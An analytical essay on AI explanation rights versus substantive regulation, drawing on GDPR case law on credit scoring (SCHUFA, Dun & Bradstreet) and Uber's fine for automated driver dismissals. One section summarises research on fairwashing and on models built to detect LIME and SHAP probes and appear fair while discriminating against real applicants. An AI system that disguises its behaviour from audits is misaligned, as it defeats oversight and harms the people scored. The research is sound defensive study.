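# Do AI explanation requirements replace rules on what AI may do? The charge of transparency-washing

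## The charge against explanation rights and the case for them

Computer systems now decide, or help to decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment. Lawmakers have often responded with a disclosure duty, which obliges the organisation behind the system to explain, report or publish something about it, whether to a regulator, the public or a single person. An explanation right lets a person affected by an automated decision demand to know how the organisation reached it. A substantive rule instead limits what the system or its operator may do, for instance by banning a use, setting a safety threshold or forbidding discrimination.

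Critics suspect that disclosure duties displace rules on what AI may do. A lender that only has to explain its scoring model can keep using it, and the explanation may make the model look respectable. Using disclosure to appear accountable while avoiding substantive rules is called transparency-washing. Defenders answer that people cannot contest a decision without knowing its grounds, and that regulators cannot control systems they cannot see. Both sides developed much of their case in debates over the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018.

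### What the GDPR requires

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person get a human to intervene, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 does not mention an explanation.

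Articles 13 to 15 come closer to a right to explanation, entitling people facing such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide this information unprompted, and Article 15 lets the person request it. An express right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which guides the interpretation of the articles but is not binding by itself.

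In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in a short workshop paper for machine-learning researchers that the GDPR created a "right to explanation". They relied at first on Recital 71 and in a later version on Articles 13 and 14. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied this in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017). They distinguished an account of how a system works in general from an account of one decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. They read the articles as granting a right only to the general account, which they called a "right to be informed". They also pointed out that during drafting, negotiators had considered requiring an explanation in Article 22 but dropped the idea.

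Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), replied that Articles 13 to 15 already contain a right to explanation, whatever one calls it. They thought the failed amendment showed little, since many proposals had failed during the negotiations. They mainly attacked the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so someone who fully understands the model can work out what it does with one person's data.

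That claim depends on the word "fully." A lender could list the features in its model without their weights. This would give an applicant a general description of the model without explaining why she was refused. Selbst and Powles acknowledge this but respond that such a list is hardly meaningful information.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the legal question in favour of the right in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, thinks it unclear whether recent case law is enough to close the gap between protection in theory and enforcement in practice. The judgment also leaves open the older policy question of how much the right helps the people who hold it.

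### Why an explanation may be the wrong remedy

The best-known sceptics are Lilian Edwards, an internet lawyer, and Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher. Their paper *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) starts with how little the right covers. Most systems that seriously affect people advise a human rather than decide alone. Article 22 would therefore miss tools like the US criminal risk scores that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in 2016, which were at least nominally advisory. Selbst and Powles note that draft guidance from European data protection authorities has since narrowed this gap, because under it a token human gesture does not count as involvement.

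Other gaps are harder to close. In 2013 the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with black Americans brought up more adverts hinting at an arrest record. It is unclear whether this involved a "decision" about Sweeney herself, or whether seeing an advert affected her significantly. The GDPR has stricter rules for decisions based on race, but to invoke them she would have had to know which data the system used, which is what she would have wanted the explanation for. Edwards and Veale find Article 15 more promising, though the recital attached to it protects trade secrets. They suspect that a similar protection explains why people made so little use of the right under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR.

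Edwards and Veale observe that in cases like the following, people harmed by algorithms wanted the harm undone, or wished it had never happened. In a magazine story that is now close to urban legend, the American retailer Target worked out from a teenager's purchases that she was pregnant and sent her offers before her father knew. Google's photo app labelled black people as gorillas. Mario Costeja González went to court to make Google remove a link about a debt he had repaid long before, and apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked it so high.

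They concede that an explanation "may surely help overturn" a machine's refusal of credit, or a wrongful refusal of bail or welfare. This concession is bigger than it looks, because Recital 71's examples, automated credit decisions and online recruitment, resemble those cases far more than they resemble Target's coupons.

Even where an explanation would help, somebody has to ask for it, understand it and act on it. Edwards and Veale describe most individuals as "time-poor, resource-poor" and lacking the necessary expertise. They compare this with online consent, where users tick a box to accept a privacy policy they have not read and cannot negotiate. The tick makes collecting their data lawful but gives them no control over it. Edwards and Veale fear that relying on explanation rights would produce a "transparency fallacy", the illusion that a right to an explanation is an effective remedy.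 This could be worse than the problem with consent, because the explanation may tell even a capable and determined person too little.

Part of that worry is technical. Many explanations of complex models are post-hoc, meaning a separate method produces them afterwards, often by fitting a simpler model to the complex one. The simpler model leaves out unusual cases. People who feel that a system has misjudged them may well be unusual cases, so the explanation could fail the people most likely to request it. Edwards and Veale acknowledged that they had no data on whether this happens.

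Their remaining objection is that data protection law gives rights to individuals, but harm can fall mainly on a group. The adverts Sweeney studied did little harm to any one person but a good deal to black Americans as a group. A woman who learns why a bank refused her does not learn whether the bank refuses women more often than men.

Edwards and Veale consider two other individual rights as alternatives to a right to explanation, erasure of personal data and portability (taking one's data to another provider), and find them only modestly useful. Removing one person's record will barely change a trained model, and official guidance excluded a system's inferences about a person from the data that person may take.

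They put more hope in impact assessments. An organisation planning high-risk processing must assess it beforehand and, if the assessment indicates a high risk, consult the regulator, who can ban the system temporarily or permanently. They also like certification, in which an outside body checks a system or its operators against a standard, perhaps one for each sector. But privacy seals have a poor record, and regulators lack money and technical staff. The authors see a danger of "formalistic bureaucratic overkill" with little real change.

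Their complaint about explanation could therefore also apply to their own remedies. The important difference is that a regulator who reads an impact assessment can stop the system, while an applicant who reads an explanation cannot. A year later, in a shorter article, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) accepted that meaningful information about algorithms was more feasible than people commonly believed. They thought this made the fallacy more tempting, but they still wanted to keep individual rights among the tools.

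### From ethics-washing to transparency-washing

A related complaint is ethics-washing, the use of voluntary ethical commitments to appear responsible and delay binding law. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. He is equally critical of the European Commission's plan to build AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. He asks why the Commission would not implement rights that already exist, and argues that recasting them as ethics turns them into "potential" rights that nobody can enforce.

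Wagner sets six minimum conditions for taking an ethical or rights-based framework seriously:

1. All relevant stakeholders take part, early and regularly.
2. Someone external and independent has oversight, though not necessarily in public.
3. The procedures for making decisions are transparent about the reasons for them.
4. There is a stable, non-arbitrary list of standards, with a plausible justification for choosing those values and rights over others.
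5. Ethics does not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
6. A clear statement sets out how the commitments relate to existing law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner is writing about voluntary ethics, not attacking explanation rights. He praises the GDPR as a much stronger approach grounded in fundamental rights, and transparency is one of his own conditions. Using his argument against explanation mandates extends it. The extension has some force, since a legal duty to explain could also help a company gain time. Its obvious weakness is that a company can abandon its ethics code whenever it likes but cannot abandon its duties under Article 15.

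Zalnieriute (2021), in *“Transparency-Washing” in the Digital Age*, examines transparency initiatives at IBM, Google and Facebook and argues that they redirect attention from the companies' power and policies to "procedural micro-issues" that have little chance of changing anything. She traces the prominence of transparency in regulatory debates to the same corporate agenda. Her examples, though, are companies' own initiatives, so they are better evidence of how firms use disclosure when they set the terms than of what happens when a legislature imposes it.

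*Seeing without Knowing* (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, gives the fullest account of why disclosure changes so little, listing ten limits of transparency. Seeing inside a system does not give people the power to change it. Exposure achieves nothing if the people in charge have no reason to fear it. An organisation can hide damaging facts among many harmless ones, and full openness can hurt vulnerable people. Individuals have to find the information, interpret it and judge its importance, and may then discover that they are, in a phrase Edwards and Veale quote, "disconnected from power".

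Hartzog, Richards and colleagues build on that list in *Against AI Half Measures* (2025). They class transparency as a half measure, along with bias reduction, ethical principles and individual control over data. In their view, half measures are too weak to deal with the risks by themselves and can leave the impression that lawmakers have done enough. They want duties of loyalty and care, rules on design, a right for individuals to sue, and a ban on the most dangerous systems. They object to disclosure on its own, but they call transparency "a necessary condition for trustworthy AI" and speak well of bills that combine disclosure with other obligations.

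The weak point in this literature is the claim that disclosure replaces substantive rules, which implies that lawmakers would otherwise have passed some. Hartzog and colleagues survey many American bills that centre on disclosure, but a survey of bills cannot show that stricter bills would have passed without them.

### The case for explanation

The simplest defence is that Article 22 gives a person the right to contest the decision, and she can hardly do so without knowing what it rested on. Selbst and Powles use this to define "meaningful" information. It must make sense to someone without technical training and enable her, at a minimum, to exercise her rights under the GDPR and human rights law. She should, for example, understand the decision well enough to tell whether she has a claim for discrimination. The explanation then serves an existing substantive rule, the ban on discrimination,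 by letting her find out that someone may have broken it.

They call the sham version an "autonomy placebo", which makes people feel less powerless without enabling them to do anything. Critics and defenders describe much the same failure, but they disagree about whether the law, properly read, already forbids it.

Selbst and Powles also argue that if a technology cannot provide what the law requires, nobody may use it without breaking or changing the law. On that view, an explanation right is partly a substantive rule, because it limits which systems an organisation may deploy. The limit could be severe. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the kind of explanation people have reason to want is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from automated systems. If so, regulators would have to either prohibit many systems or accept explanations that only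 appear to give people what they need.

Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, gave the most direct reply to the critics in a 2018 review of *Slave to the Algorithm?* for the online journal Jotwell. She warmly recommends the article but regrets its title and objects to its "almost offhand dismissal of individualized transparency". Impact assessments, codes of conduct and certification also need transparency, she argues, and the GDPR does not make companies publish their assessments. Without public oversight, companies may capture the process, or it will at least lack criticism from civil society and outside experts. She adds that explaining a decision to the person it affects supports that person's dignity and the decision's legitimacy, whether or not it changes the outcome.

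*Binary Governance* (Kaminski, 2019) develops this into a case for combining two approaches. One gives individuals due process rights, such as notice of a decision and a chance to challenge it. In the other, regulators and companies jointly oversee whole systems. The GDPR largely leaves the public out of this oversight, so individual rights may have to supply the missing accountability. Kaminski writes that they "may be necessary for producing effective systemic regulation, too". One person's story of discrimination may also persuade the public more readily than an agency's statistics, and so influence policy.

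Kaminski's later work with others combines individual rights with systemic governance. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to systemic governance. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, would have companies use the compulsory impact assessment, the tool that critics of explanation rights favour most, to fulfil those rights with "multi-layered explanations" of their systems.

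This argument answers the claim that explanation distracts from better oversight. It is a weaker answer to the problem of applicants who lack time, a lawyer and expertise, because they still have to start the process. Both sides were also forecasting. Edwards and Veale wrote before the GDPR applied, and Kaminski's idea that individual complaints would feed into general policy was still mostly a hope in 2019.

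### Three questions for each case

None of these authors sets out a common test, but their disagreement suggests three questions to ask of any disclosure duty now in force.

1. Does a substantive rule stand behind the disclosure duty? An applicant who discovers that a lender marked her down for her ethnicity can do something about it if the law forbids that. If it does not, she has learned why she lost and nothing more.

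2. Can an outsider check what the organisation discloses? A company that writes its own explanation has a reason to make it flattering, and the person who receives it usually cannot compare it with the model. A court, regulator or independent auditor with access to the system sometimes can.

3. Did disclosure lead to redress or stricter rules, or did it replace a stricter rule that someone had proposed? Order in time is not enough for the hopeful answer. Uber's drivers demanded information before the company received a fine for automated dismissals, and it still takes evidence to connect the two. The suspicious answer needs evidence as well, namely a stricter proposal that lawmakers dropped or diluted in favour of disclosure. A feeble disclosure law that never had a stricter rival may be a poor law, but it did not replace anything.

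## European credit scoring: what a required explanation can and cannot show

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated check. The customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how the agency had reached that rating. She won an order from the data protection authority and then, in October 2019, a court judgment that became final. The agency had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It told her nothing more after losing, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that she had been told enough.

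When CK went back to court, it emerged that the information the agency had given her showed very good credit, so it could hardly describe the assessment that had lost her the contract. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the agency had to explain, and whether CK must be able to check the explanation.

### When a score counts as a decision

CK had a right to an explanation only if the agency had made a solely automated decision about her, and credit agencies used to deny that they made any decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's dominant agency, told OQ, a woman whom a lender had refused a loan, that its clients made the actual decisions. It disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

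In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU rejected the credit agency SCHUFA's view that it did not make a decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On SCHUFA's view, nobody could have given OQ a useful explanation, because the agency would be exempt and the bank generally does not have the information.

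The ruling also brought these scores under Article 22, which the CJEU reads as a ban, so an agency may produce such a score only under one of the article's exceptions, such as explicit consent. The right to an explanation and the ban therefore apply to the same scores, which counts against the charge that the GDPR offers explanation instead of limits. In a press release, *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information called the judgment ground-breaking for AI-based decisions in general.

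### What the agency must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people in CK's position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of the result it produced. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if the model is complicated.

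The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither disclosing the algorithm nor describing every step in detail is enough. Its main purpose is to let CK contest the decision, and few people can do that using equations. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation.

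An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted CK to receive much more: the formula, the value she received for each factor, and other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The CJEU did not give CK a direct right to all this. An agency that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could no longer apply its law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A post on a consumer-law blog, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), welcomed this as a first step but noted that consumers still cannot demand the weights directly.

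The judges drew on guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities, then organised as the Article 29 Working Party, had revised in 2018. The guidelines tell organisations to find simple ways to convey the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but do not require them to disclose the full algorithm. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) asks for more in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI* (2020), written with the Alan Turing Institute. One of its six kinds of explanation, on fairness, covers what the organisation did to avoid biased decisions and whether it treated the person equitably. But this is only guidance, and UK law has since become more permissive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026 and now allows most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

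### What applicants got from the national courts

CK's case returned to Vienna for enforcement. In a separate Austrian case, described in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the Federal Administrative Court applied the new ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation. The agency had denied making automated decisions and said it held no specific scores for the complainant, but the proceedings showed that it had sent scores to companies in 2016 and 2018. It also claimed trade secrecy but never showed the court the supposed secrets.

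The Wiesbaden court ruled on OQ's own case in November 2025, seven years after her complaint. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, she had no record of missed payments when she applied for a 5,000-euro loan. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk". The court held that SCHUFA must say which data it used, why they predict repayment, and whether her neighbourhood counted. SCHUFA must also rank the factors by influence and explain how changes in them would alter the score. It may keep its formulas and statistical comparison groups secret. The court gave permission to appeal.

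This explanation is far better than the one OQ received in 2018, but it came more than seven years after she applied for the loan. Her regulator had sided with SCHUFA in 2020, so she needed a lawyer to get it.

Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since made such claims harder. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court ruled it was enough that the score could have affected how he was allowed to pay. The higher court overturned that judgment in June 2026. It held that the right requires a concrete automated decision that significantly affected him, and that the lower court had not established that there was one. Someone who never learns that a score led to a refusal will struggle to meet this test.

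### Two true explanations of one refusal

Suppose an applicant does get her explanation, and every word of it is true. An invented example shows how little it may tell her. A lender calculates

score = 300 + 0.1 × monthly income in euros − 80 if the applicant lives in a flagged postcode

and lends to anyone who scores at least 450. An applicant who earns 2,000 euros and lives in a flagged postcode scores 300 + 200 − 80 = 420, so the lender refuses her. "You needed an income of 2,300 euros" is a correct counterfactual explanation. So is "you needed another postcode", since without the deduction she would have scored 500. The lender can report only the first, which makes the refusal look like an ordinary judgment about income.

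Her explanation looks different beside those of other applicants, also invented:

| Monthly income | Flagged postcode | Score | Result | What the lender tells the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 euros | yes | 420 | refused | "You needed 2,300 euros" |
| 2,000 euros | no | 500 | accepted | nothing |
| 2,200 euros | yes | 440 | refused | "You needed 2,300 euros" |
| 1,400 euros | no | 440 | refused | "You needed 1,500 euros" |

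Applicants in flagged postcodes must earn 800 euros a month more than other applicants to qualify. Nobody can see this from a single refusal letter, but two refused applicants might work it out by comparing theirs.

Even the candid explanation, which mentions the postcode, would not show whether the lender discriminates against an ethnic group, because that depends on who lives in the flagged postcodes. If 60% of a minority and 10% of everyone else live there, then among applicants earning 2,000 euros the lender refuses 60% of the minority and 10% of the rest. These rates describe whole groups of applicants, so an explanation of one woman's score would not include them. A court would also want to know how well postcodes predict repayment in order to judge whether the lender has a defence.

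German law partly addresses this by restricting the data behind credit scores. Under a provision quoted in the SCHUFA judgment, a lender may use a score only if the data are demonstrably relevant and do not consist exclusively of addresses. If address data are used, the person must be told beforehand. The invented lender also uses income, so its score would be allowed under the address rule, but it would have to disclose its use of postcodes. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR when it referred OQ's case to the CJEU.

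### When the model is more complicated

The invented formula is simple enough to read, but lenders that use complex models often rely on post-hoc explanations. One popular method, LIME, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, records how the model scores each, and fits a simple model to the results. Another, SHAP, divides the difference between the applicant's score and an average score among the factors.

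SHAP's result therefore depends on the average. Suppose the invented lender's applicants earn 2,500 euros on average and a quarter of them live in flagged postcodes. The average score is then 530. The woman's score of 420 is 110 points lower, and SHAP attributes 50 of those points to her income and 60 to her postcode. If the average income were 3,000 euros instead, SHAP would attribute 100 points to her income and still 60 to her postcode. Income would replace postcode as the largest factor in her low score, even though her own details and the formula stayed the same. This matters for orders like the one in Wiesbaden, because a ranking of factors is hard to interpret if the comparison group behind it is secret.

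Counterfactual explanations have a different weakness. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a hypothetical 32-year-old applicant whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that saving more than the target can do no harm. With a complex model, either assumption can be false, even though the explanation was correct when the bank gave it.

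Their remedy is an "explanation card" on how far the advice can be trusted. In one example, an applicant needs savings of 100 Deutschmarks (the data are old). According to the card, this holds only if he does not open a checking account, and the result might change if his job or number of dependants does. It also describes similar applicants whom the model refuses for the same reason. The card would help an honest lender give honest advice, but the lender still decides what goes on it.

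### Explanations designed to mislead

A dishonest lender could publish a fairer-looking set of rules as the explanation for an unfair model and go on using the model. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) named this practice and showed how to automate it. Its program searches for short lists of if-then rules that reproduce most of an unfair model's decisions but look fairer on a chosen measure. On standard datasets about income and reoffending, it found lists that matched the original models closely and were considerably less unfair.

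The invented lender could do this by hand. The rule "we lend to anyone earning at least 1,900 euros" does not mention postcodes, and it gives a different decision from the real formula only for some applicants who earn between 1,500 and 2,300 euros. If a tenth of applicants fall in that range, the rule matches at least nine decisions in ten.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that these two explanation methods can be deceived. Both test a model on made-up cases, which often look unlike any real applicant. The researchers built models that detected the made-up cases and handled them without discriminating, while still discriminating against real people. They tried this on three datasets, one covering 1,000 German credit applicants. The model for that dataset decided by gender alone, but the explanations could be made to point to a harmless factor, such as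 the size of loan payments relative to income. SHAP was harder to fool than LIME.

These experiments show that lenders could deceive people this way, but give no evidence that any lender has. Later research suggests that an explanation can also fail without deceit. Günther and colleagues cite their own 2025 result that explanations that assign weights to factors are informative only about sufficiently simple models. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared explanation methods with the demands of several areas of European law. They concluded that existing methods do not fully satisfy any of them, falling short especially on whether the explanation is correct and how confident one can be in it.

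CK's case is the closest real parallel. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's information contradicted the facts, though the CJEU judgment does not suggest that the agency meant to deceive her. The Vienna court warned that if applicants cannot check what they receive, any company could supply incorrect information. *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) makes the same complaint about explanation in general, that the organisation under scrutiny decides what outsiders see and nobody outside checks its account. The paper calls for disclosure of the underlying material, which journalists, researchers and campaign groups could examine on behalf of people who cannot.

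### Justification, simpler models and official access

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that lenders should stop offering customers technical explanations. A judge gives reasons, based on the facts and the law, that the parties can dispute, and nobody expects her to describe which neurons fired as she decided. Górski wants lenders to give customers the same kind of reasons. Weights and formulas help developers find faults, but in studies he cites, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret such output.

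A justification would give an applicant reasons she could dispute. If the lender wrote, "We refused you because your income does not cover the repayments", she could respond with a payslip. But people can justify a decision without revealing what caused it, and the invented lender could write that sentence to the woman in the flagged postcode. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with added rules to keep them accurate, which would make plausible reasons very easy to produce. The CJEU's insistence on the procedure "actually applied" is a useful safeguard. A bank should give customers reasons that they can dispute and that its system acted on.

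Lenders can avoid much of the difficulty by using models that need no separate explanation. In April 2025 SCHUFA announced a score based on twelve criteria with published points, in place of more than 250 possible factors, so that people can calculate their own. After that, the Wiesbaden judges saw no plausible reason for continued secrecy. If the invented lender had published its points table, the 80-point deduction would have remained, but applicants, journalists and competitors could have seen it immediately.

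Regulators can go further and compare whole groups of applicants. The GDPR entitles them to all the information they need for their work, and the EU's AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code in some circumstances. But regulators don't necessarily use these powers. Hesse's regulator accepted SCHUFA's secrecy, and Nannini notes in *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* that resources and technical skill vary between EU countries.

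### The newer explanation rights

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Under Article 18(8), consumers have rights whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so there is no need to settle who made the decision. The consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her view and request a review. Lenders often do not know how an agency calculated a score, so they will presumably have to get better information from the agencies.

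Article 18(3) may matter more to the woman in the flagged postcode. It requires lenders to assess people on relevant and accurate information about their income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. It also bars them from using sensitive data, such as health data, or information from social networks. A postcode is not obviously a financial circumstance, so she could argue that the lender must not use hers. But she first has to learn that the lender used it, which is the defenders' point about explanation. CK would gain little from the directive, because an ordinary phone contract is not consumer credit.

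Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision. It applies to decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for credit scoring, if the decisions significantly affect someone in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so it can apply to the advisory tools that worried Edwards and Veale. But it applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and Górski concludes that for credit, Article 18(8) applies instead.

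The Act also contains substantive rules. It bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. It requires providers of high-risk systems to meet standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for credit scoring and other Annex III systems, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

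Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, and its original start date was 2 August 2026. But it relies on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it is debatable whether anyone can use it before December 2027. If they can, people will have a right to explanations for 16 months before the systems must meet the quality standards. Critics of explanation rights would expect this order, though the standards have only been postponed.

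Campaigners have also challenged the scores themselves. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb complained about KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency whose automated rating led an energy supplier to reject a customer automatically, without telling them. noyb's *Austrian authority forbids unlawful credit scoring by KSV1870* reports that the regulator found the rating unlawful, barred the agency from repeating it without consent, and ordered an explanation.

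In June 2026 noyb began a class action against another agency, CRIF. Its *Secret scoring* (2026) alleges that for 90% of the people CRIF scores, the result rests mainly on address, gender and age. The figure comes from a party to the lawsuit. If it is right, CRIF could easily explain its scores, but noyb would still object to them.

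## Uber drivers: from demands for information to a fine for automated dismissals

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for letting software cut drivers off from their work and for telling them too little about it. By then, drivers had spent six years demanding their data from the company. Their demands are less closely linked to the fine than they appear, which makes the case weaker evidence that explanation is a first step towards enforcing stricter rules.

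### Two groups of drivers

Uber drivers get work through an app, so Uber can dismiss them by deactivating their accounts. Drivers in France and Britain challenged this separately. On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of 21 drivers. Another 151 joined later, according to *Besluit tot oplegging bestuurlijke boete* (2024), an earlier decision by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP). The AP took over the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

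The British drivers first took Uber to court in Amsterdam in July 2020, seeking access to their data (Meyer, 2020, *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber’s algorithms know*). In October, three British drivers and one Portuguese driver filed another case, saying that an algorithm had sacked them. Uber replied that humans had been involved, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported these cases and a similar one against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company.

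The drivers wanted to know how the companies matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. Uber had answered with a PDF that described the drivers' personal data in general terms, according to WageIndicator's April 2023 summary of the data case.

### What the Amsterdam courts ordered

In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Uber's dismissals did not breach Article 22, because it accepted that Uber's process included "meaningful human intervention", the law firm De Clercq reports. Uber said its software only flagged possible fraud. A specialised team then investigated, and two team members had to agree before an account was deactivated. But the court ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, which van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe as the first time a Dutch court had recognised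 such a right.

That spring, UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) also reported a bigger win. But this was a default judgment, made without hearing Uber's side, and Uber said it would contest it.

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal reversed the finding on human review. Uber said that staff in Kraków had investigated every fraud signal by hand. But nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber could not show that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's summary of the dismissal case. It also had not shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. The court therefore treated three of the four drivers' dismissals as solely automated. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the fourth driver lost.

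Uber had to tell the three winning drivers which factors had counted in the decisions and how much weight each carried at an aggregate level, in enough detail for them to understand why they had lost their accounts. In the companion cases, the court ordered Uber and Ola to hand over personal data and explain some of their automated systems. Both companies claimed trade secrecy, but the court held that this could not justify withholding everything.

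Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, calls the rulings a partial victory because the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Under this reading, drivers would get no explanation if a manager dismissed them on an algorithm's advice. The three drivers who won qualified only because Uber failed to support its claim that people had reviewed the decisions.

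Even then, Uber did not give all of them a proper explanation. In October 2023 the District Court found that it had sent two drivers more detail about the human review, which the appeal court had already rejected, and nothing useful about the automated part. Its explanation to a third driver was sufficient, according to Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers*. Uber owed the two drivers 584,000 euros in penalties, which accrued at 4,000 euros a day, and the judge refused to cap them. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, published by the union ADCU, she said that Uber may be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" about its business model.

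### The regulator's decision

The Dutch authority told Uber in April 2021 that it was investigating the French complaints. Three fines followed. The first, 10 million euros in December 2023, largely concerned drivers' access to their data. According to CNIL's *UBER* (2024), Uber had supplied the data in an inaccessible format, given French drivers information in English, and made the request form too hard to reach in its app. The second, 290 million euros in July 2024, was for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate safeguards.

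The third fine covers conduct from 2018 to 2022 and rests on two breaches, one of which is of Article 22. Uber's systems temporarily suspended drivers they suspected of fraud, for example because a driver seemed to have taken an unnecessary detour to raise the fare. They also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) says there was a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

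Uber also breached the information duty in Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. The official summary, EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, gives a single total for both breaches, so the public cannot tell how much of the fine is for each. But Uber could have described its system perfectly to every driver and still have broken Article 22.

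Uber rejects the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings.

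Uber says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The fine seems disproportionate when divided by that number, at about 6.5 million euros per driver, but the number leaves out other years and everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

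Uber has appealed, and no court had issued a final decision as of 8 October 2026. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse such fines after years of appeals.

### Did the drivers' information lead to the fine?

The information that the British drivers won in court cannot have prompted the original French complaint, which LDH made a month before the drivers' data case began. The Dutch authority was already investigating two years before the Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain the dismissals. The two disputes also concerned different decisions. The court examined fraud dismissals that Uber said its staff had reviewed, whereas the fine is for temporary fraud suspensions and for action on low ratings.

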